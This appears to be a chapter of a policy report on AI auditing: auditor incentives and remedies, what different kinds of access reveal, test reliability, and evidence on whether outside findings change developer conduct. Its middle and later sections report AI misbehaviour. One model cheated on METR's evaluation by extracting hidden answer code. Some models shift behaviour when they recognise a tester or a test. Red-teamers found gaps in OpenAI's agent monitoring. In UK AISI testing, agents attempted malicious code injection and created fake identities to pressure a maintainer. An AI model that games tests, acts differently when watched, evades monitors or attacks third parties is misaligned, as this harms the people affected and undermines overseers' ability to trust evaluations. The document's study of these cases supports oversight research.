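Reputation probably gives new auditors the least reason to report honestly. McLennan and Park describe a theoretical market in which only some auditors are already known for honesty. Under certain conditions, those auditors refuse bribes and charge higher fees, while the others accept bribes because even a long record of refusing them would not earn them a good reputation. Many AI auditing firms are new, and outsiders can rarely check whether their reports were right, so some could be in the same position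 as the auditors who accept bribes. But buyers may learn to value accuracy. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more.

Enron also showed the limits of requiring companies to disclose what they pay their auditors for consulting. Before the scandal, the federal securities regulator had considered banning accountants from selling consulting to companies they audited, but after lobbying by the industry it mostly required companies to disclose the fees. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a summary of research by Short and Toffel, reports that auditors tend to be more lenient when they can sell a client other services and when they face more competition. These findings are a reason to worry about AI auditors that are also consulting firms, and about systems in which private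 verifiers compete for developers' business.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricted consulting by auditors but still let companies choose and pay their auditors. It also did not require companies to change auditing firms periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator had recommended such a requirement.

### How AI assessors are paid and what they can publish

Philanthropists and AI companies together provide most of the money for AI assessment organisations, according to Brundage and colleagues. An assessor funded by a foundation grant doesn't need to please a paying client, but if she tests unreleased models, she still has a reason to protect her access to the next one. *V* in the formula therefore includes the value of that access as well as the next fee.

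Developers and assessors usually negotiate each contract privately, so regulators and the public seldom learn what it covers or what it lets the assessor publish. If a report doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether the assessor looked and found nothing, never had permission to look, or found something she wasn't allowed to publish. Bad publicity after an honest report may also discourage developers from allowing another one.

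An assessor can sometimes offer reassurance without publishing everything. METR, for example, read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Its embedded evaluators at Anthropic have broader publication rights, but these come from an agreement with one company, so readers can't assume that other assessors have similar terms.

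The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* claims that evaluation organisations sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against regulation. Fear of losing access could create that incentive. But a law requiring audits would also bring evaluators more work and make them harder to dismiss, so they could just as easily have an incentive to support it.

Nobody seems to have rechecked a large sample of AI assessments the way the engineering colleges rechecked Gujarat's audits. Experience in other industries makes some bias likely, but its size in AI is unknown.

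### Making honesty cheaper for AI auditors

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the auditor's calculation. The table applies some of them to the invented firm from the start of this section, which expects $500,000 in future profit from its client. In this example, rotation forces the firm to give up the client soon, which reduces that profit to $200,000. Assignment by an outside body reduces the extra risk of losing the client from 60 percentage points to 5. The rechecks cover one audit in five and catch every false report among them.

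| Arrangement | Cost of honesty to the auditor | Exposure must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the auditor | $300,000 | $6 million |
| Rotation | $120,000 | $2.4 million |
| Rechecks | $300,000 | $1.25 million |
| Assignment by an outside body | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Assignment and rechecks | $25,000 | about $104,000 |

The ranking depends on these numbers, and in practice rechecks of AI audits would miss a lot. But the table shows why the remedies work better together, as Duflo and colleagues argue.

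If auditors are assigned to developers, their fees need to be fixed, because an auditor who set her own price could demand extra for a favourable report from a developer that had no one else to turn to. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund auditors, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, an industry levy, or some combination. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Cost is not a major obstacle, since a levy of 0.1% on a developer with $5 billion in revenue would raise $5 million a year, enough for several of the more thorough audits that are currently feasible.

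American legislators have not taken this route. Illinois developers will hire and pay their own auditors, and LawAI notes that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot too. Illinois and California ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring her again.

Rotation only partly solves the problem of rehiring. Gujarat's three-year limit failed, probably because auditors who had to leave one plant still wanted the next to know they were lenient. Rotation also discards what an auditor has learned about a developer, which is a serious loss when so few firms can do the work. More of that knowledge would be kept if auditors served a fixed term of several years and the developer could neither dismiss them early nor renew their contracts. This would work best if someone other than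 the developer chose the next auditor.

Cooling-off periods address an individual auditor's hope of getting a job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues want people to have to wait both before joining a company they have audited and before auditing a former employer. California's AB 1405 seems to restrict job-seeking only during the audit.

Rechecks would also make secret payments riskier, which assignment alone can't do. The FRONTIER Act would allow rechecks but sets no fixed share of audits to recheck, and the Illinois act doesn't provide for them.

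Liability would increase *L* by letting victims or investors sue an auditor over a careless or false report. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* examines this idea for fresh produce, where suppliers often pay for their own audits and auditors have a reason to inflate the scores. Shareholders already sue financial auditors, but an overview listed by Harvard Business School reports that the number of these lawsuits has fallen since a 1995 reform and that courts have dismissed more of them.

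An AI auditing firm also can't lose more than it owns. If the firm in the table had $3 million in assets, a 5% chance of losing everything would cost it $150,000 on average, half of what honest reporting would cost it. With rechecks, the same $3 million would be enough to keep it honest. The FRONTIER Act would therefore weaken the effect of its own rechecks by protecting verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

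## Whether auditors can see what matters

An auditor with no reason to lie can still pass a dangerous system. Auditors in Gujarat knew which outlet to sample and which pollutants to look for, but an AI auditor may see only part of a developer's work, and her tests may not measure the danger she is worried about.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose a developer says its chatbot will not help anyone make a pathogen. An auditor has *black-box access* if she can only type requests into the public product and read the replies. She can check whether the chatbot refuses the requests she thinks of, but there are too many possible requests to try them all.

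Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If a failure occurs in a share *f* of conversations, an auditor who holds *n* test conversations will miss it with probability

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such failures in that time. The 90% figure assumes that the tests resemble what real users type.

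An auditor with only black-box access can't tell which part of the system refused a request. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that she can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. If the developer gives her a version with few safeguards, she can find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

The auditor may still not know whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed, and to find out she needs access to the model's internals. A language model consists largely of *weights*, numbers set during training, and it computes temporary values called *activations* each time it answers. *White-box access* lets an auditor examine both and *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost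 entirely undid the safety measures built into large language models. *Grey-box access* is more limited, and might include some activations or the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it produces before an answer.

Training data and records can show where a problem came from. They can also show whether the developer trained the model on the auditor's test questions, which would make a good score meaningless.

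Internal documents show what the company knew and decided. The auditor might find an email warning that a filter was weak, and minutes showing that executives released the product anyway. In the running example, documents could reveal that the developer considered the $10 million safety measure and rejected it, which no test of the model would show.

Interviews help an auditor find out whether people do what the documents describe. An engineer might tell her that staff approve a required safety check without reading the results. Brundage and colleagues also list as methods having informal conversations, attending meetings, and following a procedure from start to finish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters more than access to documents.

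Special access can hinder an audit. To find out whether a company would notice a criminal splitting a harmful task between several accounts, an auditor has to look like an ordinary customer. She can't test the company's usual controls if it has exempted her account from them.

In early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, the known voluntary audits of leading proprietary models used black-box access and limited documentation. Some companies had resisted deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. That may be true of average performance, but it is much less convincing for rare failures and suppressed abilities.

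### Protecting what auditors see

Developers have good reason to limit access, because someone might steal the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without letting them copy its weights. This would provide most of the benefits of white-box access.

Auditors also have material to keep secret, chiefly their test questions. Brundage and colleagues describe a pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, to hide each side's material from the other. So far the method has worked only on small systems that aren't in commercial use. Simpler precautions include having auditors work on company premises or on monitored laptops.

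Attackers can target an auditor's own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and used up many of its credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident gave anyone sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

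METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality in a separate account of its precautions. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues to check the work.

### What a test result means

Even with full access, an auditor needs tests that measure what they are meant to measure. A written virology exam, for instance, measures knowledge, but the danger depends partly on whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory.

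Small details of a test can affect its results more than the choice of model does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Among 17 text models, the disclosure rate for direct questions ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who used a single wording could easily rank the models wrongly.

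Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*, and an auditor who does it badly will underestimate the danger. The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a June 2026 evaluation by the British institute in which scores changed with how much computing a model could use and how many attempts it had. Anthropic likewise warns that its tests may find different failure rates in different models partly because its researchers didn't find the set-up most likely to make each model fail.

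A clean result from a weak test is therefore worth little. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability *p* that the model has a dangerous ability, and her test has a chance *e* of revealing that ability if it exists. If the test never gives false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *pe*).

Suppose the probability *p* that a model has the ability is 20% before testing. If a test that would reveal the ability 60% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If the test would reveal it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 18%. In either case, an auditor could truthfully report finding no evidence of the ability, so readers need to know how likely the test was to reveal it.

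METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how uncertain a measurement can be. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

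| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. That conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own results.

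Measurement is getting harder as models improve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new METR tests of skills that could speed up AI research and warned that these skills are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Open-ended work is closer to what researchers do but harder to score.

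Results also go out of date when a developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes substitute a weaker version without telling the evaluator when their computers are overloaded. One early tool, stampr-AI, looks for changes in the pattern of a model's responses. An auditor can use a tool like this to detect that something has changed, but she still has to work out whether the change matters for safety.

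### Models that respond to who is asking

Auditors usually assume that an AI system treats them as it would treat anyone else. A study that Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published with the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026 casts doubt on this assumption.

They mainly tested Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can include the user's email address in the text the model receives. They gave the models 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models then did four kinds of task in which the user's identity should not have affected the answer:

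- choosing what to do in an ethical dilemma, and saying how likely they were to follow through
- estimating their chance of solving a hard problem
- grading an AI system's answer
- responding to requests that were borderline harmful

The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's stated confidence that it would follow through was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, which suggests both the employer and the famous name had an effect.

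The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in following through fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, another well-known figure, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With Askell, 22 models reported lower confidence in following through, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. However, the identities with the largest effect may vary between models. When the researchers tested all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th by overall effect size.

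Auditors can't rely on a model's reasoning text to reveal whether the user's identity changed its behaviour. The user's identity appeared in 30% of the reasoning texts from Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of those from the older GLM-4.6. It appeared in fewer than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

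The study doesn't show that any model hid a dangerous ability from an auditor. Several measures were the models' statements about themselves, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested. But safety tests often use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that occurs only with real, recognisable people. An auditor who logs in with an address from a famous safety organisation might also see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees.

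An auditor with only black-box access can repeat her tests under several identities and compare the results, but this will catch differences only between the identities she tries. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko that sampling ordinary use would not help people anticipate new problems.

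Models can also recognise that they are in a test, whoever is running it. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But a later model that misbehaved less in tests might be either safer or better at avoiding detection. METR argues that outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

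### What assessors received in 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most evaluators still had the same access as the public. Even those with more access rarely had more than a few weeks with a model before its release, and often had only days. Evaluators seldom if ever saw training data or model internals, and pilots that included chains of thought were short and limited.

It is hard to say how much time evaluators usually get now. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen gathered the public figures with help from an AI model and found that many developers had not disclosed how long outsiders tested a model. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind, don't name the outsiders either, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR publishes more about its terms than most assessors, so the evidence depends heavily on one organisation.

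METR's access improved during the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

METR had also begun to see more documents. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, based on the unredacted version. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered another Anthropic report, METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. That report relied substantially on evidence that readers could not see, and METR tried to mark where such evidence had influenced its own conclusions.

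OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol model, a version without safety restrictions, the raw chain of thought, a technical guide and answers about OpenAI's safety practices. It also told METR about internal incidents. METR did not list weights, training data or staff interviews among what it received.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

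Later arrangements gave assessors deeper access to the companies. According to an October 2026 report in METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In November METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the study was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America. Assessors can thus learn much more than before, but the public still has to take much of what they report on trust.

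Assessors don't always need a developer's permission to evaluate a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and METR did three of them without the developer's involvement. All three covered Chinese models with published weights, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Anyone can examine the internals of such a model, but they can't see the company's training records and documents or interview its staff unless the company cooperates. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.

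METR says it accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access and free use of their models.

### The shortage of auditors

METR, at least, is limited more by a shortage of people than by money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she could raise the funds to expand her team many times over but could not find the people. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, METR had 35 staff in August and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. The top salary is about the price of a basic audit.

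Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Giving each of the six companies that signed the White House accord a team of that size would take 36 people, and METR's whole staff in August was 35.

The laws under discussion would need many more auditors. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts proposal under which independent verification organisations would see models in advance and question developers. She reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few organisations could meet that standard alone, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues expect specialist firms to work together on audits.

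They also suggest training university researchers to audit part-time. Many people at universities have the technical skills, but they would have to learn to examine a company as well as a model. Even skilled assessors need expensive computing to run their tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are putting pressure on evaluators as development speeds up.

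AI could take over some auditing work, such as repeating tests and searching logs. It seems less ready to decide what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Whether to wait for better science

Because of these problems, some people think research should come before routine auditing. In 2024, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that developing the science was its top priority, and that whether it would also conduct audits depended partly on hiring enough people to do both. If a law required dozens of audits next year, many of the people who could improve the tests would be running the existing ones instead. Official standards could also make poor tests harder to replace.

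Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger that demanding more than auditors can deliver will encourage them to cut corners. But they think demand for audits will help produce the missing expertise, and point to the laboratories that test consumer products as an example. New firms start up each year to test for hazards in new kinds of product, and accreditation bodies check whether laboratories are competent. Regulation was often needed to get every manufacturer to take part. On this view, assessors learn what access and tests they need by doing assessments, so waiting for the science to mature could delay audits indefinitely.

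Product testing gives more reason to expect enough AI auditors than to expect good auditing methods. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that modern food safety rests on more than a century of research. Auditors also supply what their clients reward. In Gujarat, the science of measuring pollution was well established and the law required audits, yet plants bought cheap, inaccurate ones until researchers changed the auditors' incentives. AI developers that choose their own auditors may likewise pay for quick reports instead of better tests.

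The case for waiting is also stronger for some questions than for others. An auditor can check whether a company followed its release procedure or ran the tests it described without a new science of AI. Two people found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. It is much harder to establish whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, or would behave well in a situation that didn't look like a test. Developers will keep releasing models before anyone can answer such questions reliably, so a law could require auditors to check company conduct now and to state how uncertain their other findings are. METR showed its uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing three estimates and endorsing none of them.

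## Whether outside findings have changed what developers do

Even an honest auditor with all the access she needs may have no effect, because the developer can ignore her report. Developers also revise their products all the time, so a product that improves after an audit might have improved without one.

Researchers try to separate these possibilities by comparing companies that someone examined with similar companies that nobody did. Write *A*₀ and *A*₁ for the error rate of the examined companies before and after, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ for the error rate of the others at the same times. The estimated effect of the examination is

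(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀).

The estimate is fair only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Studies of AI seldom have all four numbers.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. Some existing collections of test faces were less than a quarter female and included very few dark-skinned people, so a good average score could hide bad results for some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used the products as any paying software developer would.

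In December 2017 they sent each company the results without naming the others, which gave it time to respond. They published the study, called Gender Shades, with all three names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The table shows the share of faces that each product got wrong:

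| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and the new versions improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the companies' products had served worst. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini suspect that naming several rivals together added to the pressure, since none would want to be the last to fix the problem.

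In 2018 Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, as one would expect if publicity caused the named companies' improvement. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their earlier error rates are unknown. To match Microsoft's fall of 19 percentage points for darker-skinned women, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 51%, which is worse than random guessing. Amazon therefore probably did not improve as much as Microsoft, but a general improvement across the industry could still explain part of Microsoft's fall.

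The comparison group was also small, with only two companies, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to Gender Shades. If the publicity had also put some pressure on Kairos, the comparison would understate the effect of publicity.

In the second test, Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17% for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. IBM had reported 3.5% on its own imitation of the Gender Shades test, but it had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Without an outside retest, the public would probably have believed that IBM had nearly solved the problem.

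### What the companies fixed

An audit named Amazon in 2019, and Amazon then released a new version of its product too. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested that version in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, along with products from Microsoft and Clarifai. No earlier public audit had covered Clarifai. For each product, they measured the gap between its highest and lowest accuracy across groups of people. For gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon and 19.1 at Clarifai.

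Amazon's gap seems to have closed only after researchers named the company, which strengthens the case that publicity matters. The evidence is still imperfect, since celebrity photographs may be easier for software than those of members of parliament, and the companies may have trained their products on some of the same faces.

The products also guessed people's ages, which no public audit had tested. Microsoft's and Amazon's products both had accuracy gaps of about 29 points and were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Clarifai's gap was smaller, at 11 points, but its product guessed ages badly for everyone. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that someone has publicly tested.

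Nobody had measured the age gap before, so it might have been even larger earlier. It also makes sense for a company to start with the fault that is getting the most attention. But customers may wrongly take a good result on gender as evidence that the product treats people fairly in general.

Campaigners and members of Congress also cited Gender Shades when they questioned sales of face recognition to the police. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon said it would pause police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. These decisions came during nationwide protests over racial justice, so it is impossible to say how much the study contributed.

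### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. These employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it.

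For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, since it applies only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software could therefore disagree about whether the law applied to them. An employer might also have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance"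 for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit or notice can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

When disclosure is voluntary, silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That employer did change its conduct, though the change may have helped it avoid an audit more than it helped applicants.

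Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that threshold, and several knew of clients that had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

Employers had a financial reason to hide bad results. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The law put the duty on employers, although most of them rent their software from other companies, so a developer would face pressure only if its customers complained or left.

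Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Most audits showed no sign of a ratio below 0.8, but many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and including them could change the results. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.82. If the tool also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio would be about 0.68.

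Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. Without them, nobody can check whether a tool became fairer.

### Who checked the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

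The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked resources, and it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Applicants rarely know whether a tool screened them, so few can complain.

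The department may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The most useful change would be for the department to look for employers that failed to publish a required audit.

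Few employers faced a good audit under Local Law 144, so the law provides little evidence on whether such audits change conduct. It is better evidence of how companies behave when they decide for themselves whether a rule applies and rarely expect anyone to check.

### Frontier developers in 2026

Developers of the most advanced models have fixed some faults that outsiders found, at least when they had invited the outsiders to look. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test by METR and Redwood Research of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The testers read OpenAI's code and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen of its staff, and gave the company a 61-page report. They concentrated on how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable it. One gap was that, when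 the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards.

According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it had in use, though METR had not checked this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

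The patches are fairly good evidence that the outsiders' findings changed what OpenAI did, because OpenAI didn't know about some of the flaws until the outsiders found them. The wider monitoring is weaker evidence, because OpenAI was already changing the system when the test began, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer had given it a strong reason to continue.

In March, METR (2026) reported a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. A METR employee found several new flaws in the company's monitoring and security systems, and Anthropic had patched some of them by the time of the report. None of the flaws seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own assessment of the risk of sabotage.

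In both cases the developer wanted to know about the faults, and the outsiders gave it information it lacked. The developer in the running example, however, already knows that its $10 million measure is missing. METR's work shows that outsiders can correct a developer's mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether they can change a decision the developer made to save money.

A more publicly embarrassing case occurred in Britain in late July, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of several models and some of them acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to put malicious code into a software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's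 Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute as finding 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

The institute published its account about a week later, although its own test had caused the incident. Anthropic was already reviewing four earlier incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests, and it promised to examine the institute's transcripts as well. In October it reported on them in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

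Publication therefore led Anthropic to explain itself in public, which is part of accountability in Bovens's sense. It is harder to show that Anthropic made its models safer as a result. The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario but said more often that they were being tested. So the better behaviour may not be a real improvement, and even a real improvement might have come from work Anthropic began before the incident.

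None of these frontier cases has a comparison group. Older industries provide better evidence because inspectors visit thousands of workplaces, and researchers can compare these with workplaces the inspectors did not visit.

### Random inspections and certificates

California's workplace safety agency has chosen some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Because the choice was random, the inspected workplaces were unlikely to have been safer or more careful from the start.

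Relative to the other workplaces, injury rates at the inspected ones fell 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The data are consistent with a fall in injury rates of anywhere from about 2% to 18%. The researchers found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Serious injuries fell too, which is hard to explain by employers discouraging workers from reporting injuries after an inspection, since that would mainly hide minor ones. A more important doubt is that the study can't separate the effects of inspectors pointing out hazards, ordering repairs and imposing fines. Inspectors also look for hazards that are easy to recognise, such as a saw without a guard, and AI has few hazards like that.

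The companies in California did not choose who inspected them, and neither did the plants that cut their pollution in the Gujarat experiment.

Johnson (2020) studied publicity separately in *Regulation by Shaming*. From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about companies fined more than a certain amount. Companies just above and just below that amount had committed similar violations, but the agency usually publicised only those above it. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry and area broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would.

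The response of local employers to news of a neighbour's fine is stronger evidence than Gender Shades that publicity changes behaviour. But those employers knew that the same inspectors could visit them. A frontier developer that reads about a rival's failure may not expect anyone to look for the same fault in its own systems.

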